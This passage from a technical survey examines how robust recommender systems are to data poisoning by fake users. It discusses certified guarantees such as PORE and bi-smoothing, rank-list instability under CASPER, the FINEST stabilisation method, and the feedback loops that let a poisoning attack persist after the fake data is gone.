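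The guarantee also holds only for a small number of fake users. With 943 users and subsets of 200, ten fake users give a σ of about 2, while the largest possible item probability is 0.21. Even under the joint test, PORE could then guarantee a film only if more than 95% of the recommenders trained with the user's ratings recommended it. Ten fake users are about 1% of the users, a common attack size in the experiments. Smaller subsets tolerate more fake users but give weaker guarantees when there are only one or two.

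The procedure computes r from a clean table of ratings, but an operator who suspects an attack does not know which ratings are clean. Jia and colleagues suggest that a clean table could be a sample from honest data, but collecting one requires some way to verify the users in it.

### Keeping a target item off the list

Suppose PORE guarantees that nine of a user's ten recommendations will survive an attack. An attacker can still put a target item in the remaining place, which is enough for a seller who wants to promote one product. Because the guarantee does not cover order, that item may even appear first. Jia and colleagues limit their claim to untargeted attacks and leave bounding the number of real users who see a target item to future work.

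Keeping a target off the list is harder because, under the limits in their proof, ten other items must each beat it even if every subset that contains a fake votes for the target. Each of these items needs a probability more than σ above the target's. The joint test doesn't help, because the attacker no longer has to divide the false votes among ten items and can give them all to the target.

With 1,000 users, subsets of 100 and one fake user, each of the ten items would need a probability above 0.011, so the ten probabilities would have to total more than 0.11. If every recommender names only one item, a user's item probabilities add up to at most 0.1. The vote then cannot guarantee exclusion for any user, although it can still guarantee overlap.

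Letting every recommender name ten items would help. The tenth item on the final list would then have to appear in just over 11% of the recommendations made to the user. Jia and colleagues use one item per recommender by default, because that setting guarantees some overlap against more fakes. An operator might therefore need different settings against a saboteur and against a dishonest seller.

Lai, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Node-aware Bi-smoothing*, published a later guarantee for recommenders, which also concerns overlap. They limit each fake user to a fixed number of ratings, which is realistic because an account that has rated the whole catalogue is easy to spot. Before training each recommender, they delete every user with probability p_n, and every rating of the remaining users with probability p_e. All the ratings of ρ fakes with τ ratings each disappear with probability

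$$\hat p=\left(p_n+(1-p_n)\,p_e^{\,\tau}\right)^{\rho}$$

If users and ratings are each deleted with probability 0.9, no ratings from ten fake users with ten ratings each remain in 51% of the training sets, compared with 35% if only users are deleted. However, deleting both leaves each recommender with about 1% of the ratings to learn from.

The results on MovieLens-100k, with at most ten ratings per fake user, were better than PORE's. The table gives certified precision for lists of ten, except in the top row, which gives ordinary precision.

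| Fake users | PORE | Lai and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.3% | 20.9% |
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| 10 | 1.5% | 1.8% |

With three fake users, the improved method guarantees an average of 0.8 wanted films per list, compared with 2.1 when there is no attack. The comparison with PORE slightly favours the improved method, because PORE's guarantee holds even if the fake users rate every item. A non-exhaustive search for later work found no other certificate for recommenders, and none that guarantees a target item will stay off real users' lists.

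### One person's record and everyone's list

A certificate gives a lower limit on stability, and the lists may be much more stable than that. Oh et al. (2022) measured stability directly in *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*. They trained four sequential recommenders, which predict a user's next item from the previous ones. They then changed one interaction by one user, retrained with the same random seed, and compared every user's lists.

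The lists changed for all users, including those with no connection to the altered record, but their quality hardly changed. Oh and colleagues measured quality by the mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which averages 1 divided by the rank of the item that the user chose next. Deleting one random interaction changed MRR by less than 0.001 for all four recommenders.

Researchers have proposed two reasons why changing one training record can reorder a recommended list. First, the change slightly alters one training step and therefore every later step, and the differences grow over many passes through the data. Second, training rewards the recommender only for ranking the chosen item highly, so the order of the other items is loosely determined and easily disturbed.

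If small differences grow during training, early records should matter most. Oh and colleagues used this idea in the CASPER method, which draws an arrow from each interaction to the same user's next interaction and to the next interaction with the same item. CASPER then changes the interaction from which the most later interactions can be reached by following the arrows. On Foursquare, a dataset of 192,602 visits to places, deleting a random visit gave the recommender LatentCross an average RBO of 0.93. Deleting the visit that CASPER chose gave 0.67, and replacing the place in that visit with an unpopular one gave 0.52.

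The RBO figures from Oh and colleagues probably describe the order of the whole catalogue rather than the top of the list. They state that two randomly shuffled lists have an RBO of about 0.5, which is the baseline when all depths count equally, but their formula with p = 0.9 gives about 0.01 for two random orders of 1,000 items. With a baseline of 0.5, the last of their RBO figures would mean that one altered record had made the order of the catalogue almost random. The Jaccard figures for the top ten are easier to interpret.

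This instability lets an attacker disrupt lists more than control them. CASPER finds a record that changes many lists, but it does not choose which items move up. A different random seed might also change the lists considerably, and Oh and colleagues fixed the seed to exclude that effect. Users of a regularly retrained recommender may therefore experience many of these changes even without an attack. Under CASPER's changes, users who already received poor recommendations had less stable lists than others.

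### Holding lists steady with FINEST

In *FINEST*, Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2024) propose a way to stabilise a recommender that is already trained. They record its list for every training example as a reference. They then continue training on data in which they randomly delete, replace or insert a few interactions, with a different random choice in each pass. An extra loss penalises departures from the reference list. If f is the new score and i₁, i₂, … are the items in their reference order, the loss is

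$$\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\max\bigl(f(i_{k+1})-f(i_k)+\lambda_1,\,0\bigr)+\sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\bigl(f(i_{k+K})-f(i_k)+\lambda_2,\,0\bigr)$$

The left-hand sum preserves the order of the top K items, and the right-hand sum keeps the next K items below them. Both have the same form as the pairwise loss of Ranking SVM. The margins λ₁ and λ₂ set how far apart the scores should be.

The tests deleted a random 0.1% of the training interactions, and compared top-ten lists with and without the deletion. LastFM contains music-playing histories.

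| Data set | Recommender | Jaccard without FINEST | Jaccard with FINEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LastFM | TiSASRec | 0.275 | 0.659 |
| LastFM | BERT4Rec | 0.316 | 0.482 |
| LastFM | LSTM | 0.269 | 0.590 |
| Foursquare | TiSASRec | 0.273 | 0.651 |
| Foursquare | BERT4Rec | 0.354 | 0.508 |
| Foursquare | LSTM | 0.168 | 0.412 |

For TiSASRec on LastFM, the overlap rose from about four shared items in ten to about eight. Its accuracy on the unaltered data also improved a little, with MRR rising from 0.154 to 0.164. An adapted version of Adversarial Poisoning Training, the defence that adds extra profiles, reached a Jaccard similarity of only 0.297 on the same recommender.

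Most of the benefit seems to come from the reference lists. In a test of BERT4Rec on LastFM against CASPER's deletions, the full method raised Jaccard similarity from 0.316 to 0.476. Similarity was 0.435 without the simulated changes to the data and 0.366 without the extra loss.

This dependence on reference lists is a weakness if the attack happened before the lists were made. A recommender that has already learned to show a target item will have it in its reference lists, and FINEST will then train the new model to keep it there. An operator could use lists from before the attack, but would have to know when it began. The results are also purely experimental, and Oh and colleagues tested random changes and CASPER's changes but did not test fake users who all promote the same item.

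### Stability without a correct answer

A recommender that shows everyone the same ten bestsellers can score perfectly on overlap and order however many fake users join, but it is nearly useless to anyone with particular tastes. Stability is therefore valuable only when the recommendations are also good, which is harder to establish for a list than for a label.

A photo of a cat has one correct label, which people can check without knowing what the classifier answered, but a user may be happy with many different lists. Jia and colleagues identify the main difference between the two problems as that an input to a classifier has one true label, while a user has several true items. In their tests, the true items are films that the user rated in data held back from training, so recommending a film that the user would have loved but never encountered counts as a mistake.

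A change in a recommended list is not in itself evidence of harm, since a new film may displace an old one because of false ratings or because people like it. To measure the effect of an attack, researchers compare the poisoned recommender with one trained on the same data without the fake ratings. They can do this because they added the fake ratings themselves, whereas an operator has only the recommender trained on the data it received.

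Graded search results are closer to classification, because professional judges can say whether a page answers a query. But their grades allow many good orders. If a query has 24 pages and half are graded fair, as in Yahoo's American data, rearranging the twelve fair pages among themselves doesn't change nDCG.

### When honest users disagree

Robust averages work best when honest records are close together, as they are when people label a photo of a cat. If 95 of 100 honest labels are "cat" and an attacker adds ten "dog" labels, "cat" still has a large majority, with 95 of 110 labels.

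Suppose 52 honest users give a film one star and 48 give it five, so the median rating is 1. An attacker who adds five 5-star ratings raises the median to 5, although the average rises only from 2.92 to 3.02. If all 100 honest users had given the film four stars, the attacker would need at least 100 false ratings to move the median. The median offers little protection when opinions are divided, because the false ratings are no more extreme than nearly half of the honest ones.

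Better statistics cannot fully solve the problem. Ten accounts that like the same unknown film and otherwise have ordinary histories may belong to ten members of a film club, or to one person promoting the film. If the histories are identical in both cases, a method that uses only the histories must treat them identically, so it either lets the promoter influence recommendations or ignores the club.

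The smallest group a recommender is meant to serve limits how robust it can be. If ten real fans can get a film recommended to similar users, so can ten convincing fake accounts. An operator could require a hundred fans instead, but groups with fewer than a hundred members would then get worse recommendations. Information from outside the users' histories, such as verified purchases, can help distinguish real users from fake ones, but only to the extent that it is hard to fake.

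The same difficulty arises when clients send model updates, since a client with unusual data sends an unusual update. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui, Villemaud and colleagues, 2022) links the two settings. A Byzantine participant may send anything, including false gradients. If the two threats are equivalent, limiting users to ratings and clicks does not by itself make a recommender safer than one that accepts their model updates.

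### When the list produces the next training data

A recommender's list affects what people click on and buy, and the operator trains the next version of the model on those clicks and purchases, whereas an image classifier's label usually has no effect on the next photo that someone takes.

Suppose a shop retrains its recommender every month and lists a product if it received at least 100 clicks in the previous month. One product gets 20 clicks a month while unlisted and would get 150 if listed. An attacker adds 80 false clicks in January, so the shop lists the product in February. The product then receives 150 real clicks, which keep it on the list in March without any further attack, even though the false clicks are no longer in the training data.

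If the listed product got only 90 clicks, the shop would drop it from the list again after one month. A bad product can therefore leave the list without anyone intervening, but a mediocre one may stay because people click on what they see. Propensity weighting counteracts this, but it has less click data for the product that lost its place, since items that nobody sees get no clicks.

The loop also undermines certificates. PORE assumes that fake users add rows to the table and that real users' rows stay unchanged, which holds for the first training run after the attack. If 5,000 real people then see a changed list and some of them click on the target, their rows differ from what they would have been without the attack. In the next run, the number of altered rows may be far above e, even though the attacker has added no more accounts. Deleting the fake accounts would then leave the real users'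 altered rows in place.

Bose and Lessard (2025), in *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, address part of this problem for models that learn continuously from human feedback. They note that most research on certificates assumes an attacker who alters the data once, before training begins. An attacker who watches the model learn and responds can be significantly more powerful. They present a method for computing guaranteed limits on such an attacker's effect and use those limits to design more robust learning algorithms. Their work does not concern recommenders, where honest users also respond to the model.

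### What carries over from classification

Much of the mathematics of classifier robustness still applies to recommended lists if the question has two possible answers. Whether item A ranks above item B for a given user is a classification problem with two labels, so a certificate for classifiers can cover it. Certifying ten such comparisons, one between each listed item and the target, is enough to prove that the target stays off a list of ten. Proving that the set of ten films stays exactly the same in a catalogue of 1,682 would require certifying 16,720 comparisons, one for each pair of a listed and an unlisted film.

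Voting among models trained on random subsets of users also carries over from classification to recommendation. The probability that a subset contains no fake users depends only on the numbers of real users, fake users and users drawn, whether the models vote for labels or for films. In both settings, smaller subsets are more likely to be free of fakes but give each model less training data. Robust averages and training against small shifts in a model's parameters were also adapted from classification, but they protect the quantity they were designed for and not necessarily the recommended list.

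A cautious classifier can return two labels when the evidence does not separate them. *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems* (2025) uses tools from stable classification to apply the same idea to rankings. When items are nearly tied, its method returns a set of possible answers, and the paper proves that this makes top-k selection and full rankings stable under slight changes to the training data. For example, if the tenth and eleventh products have scores of 0.700 and 0.699, a shop could show both. This would keep one stray click from removing the tenth product, but it would also let an attacker get a target item shown by raising its score almost to that of the tenth product.
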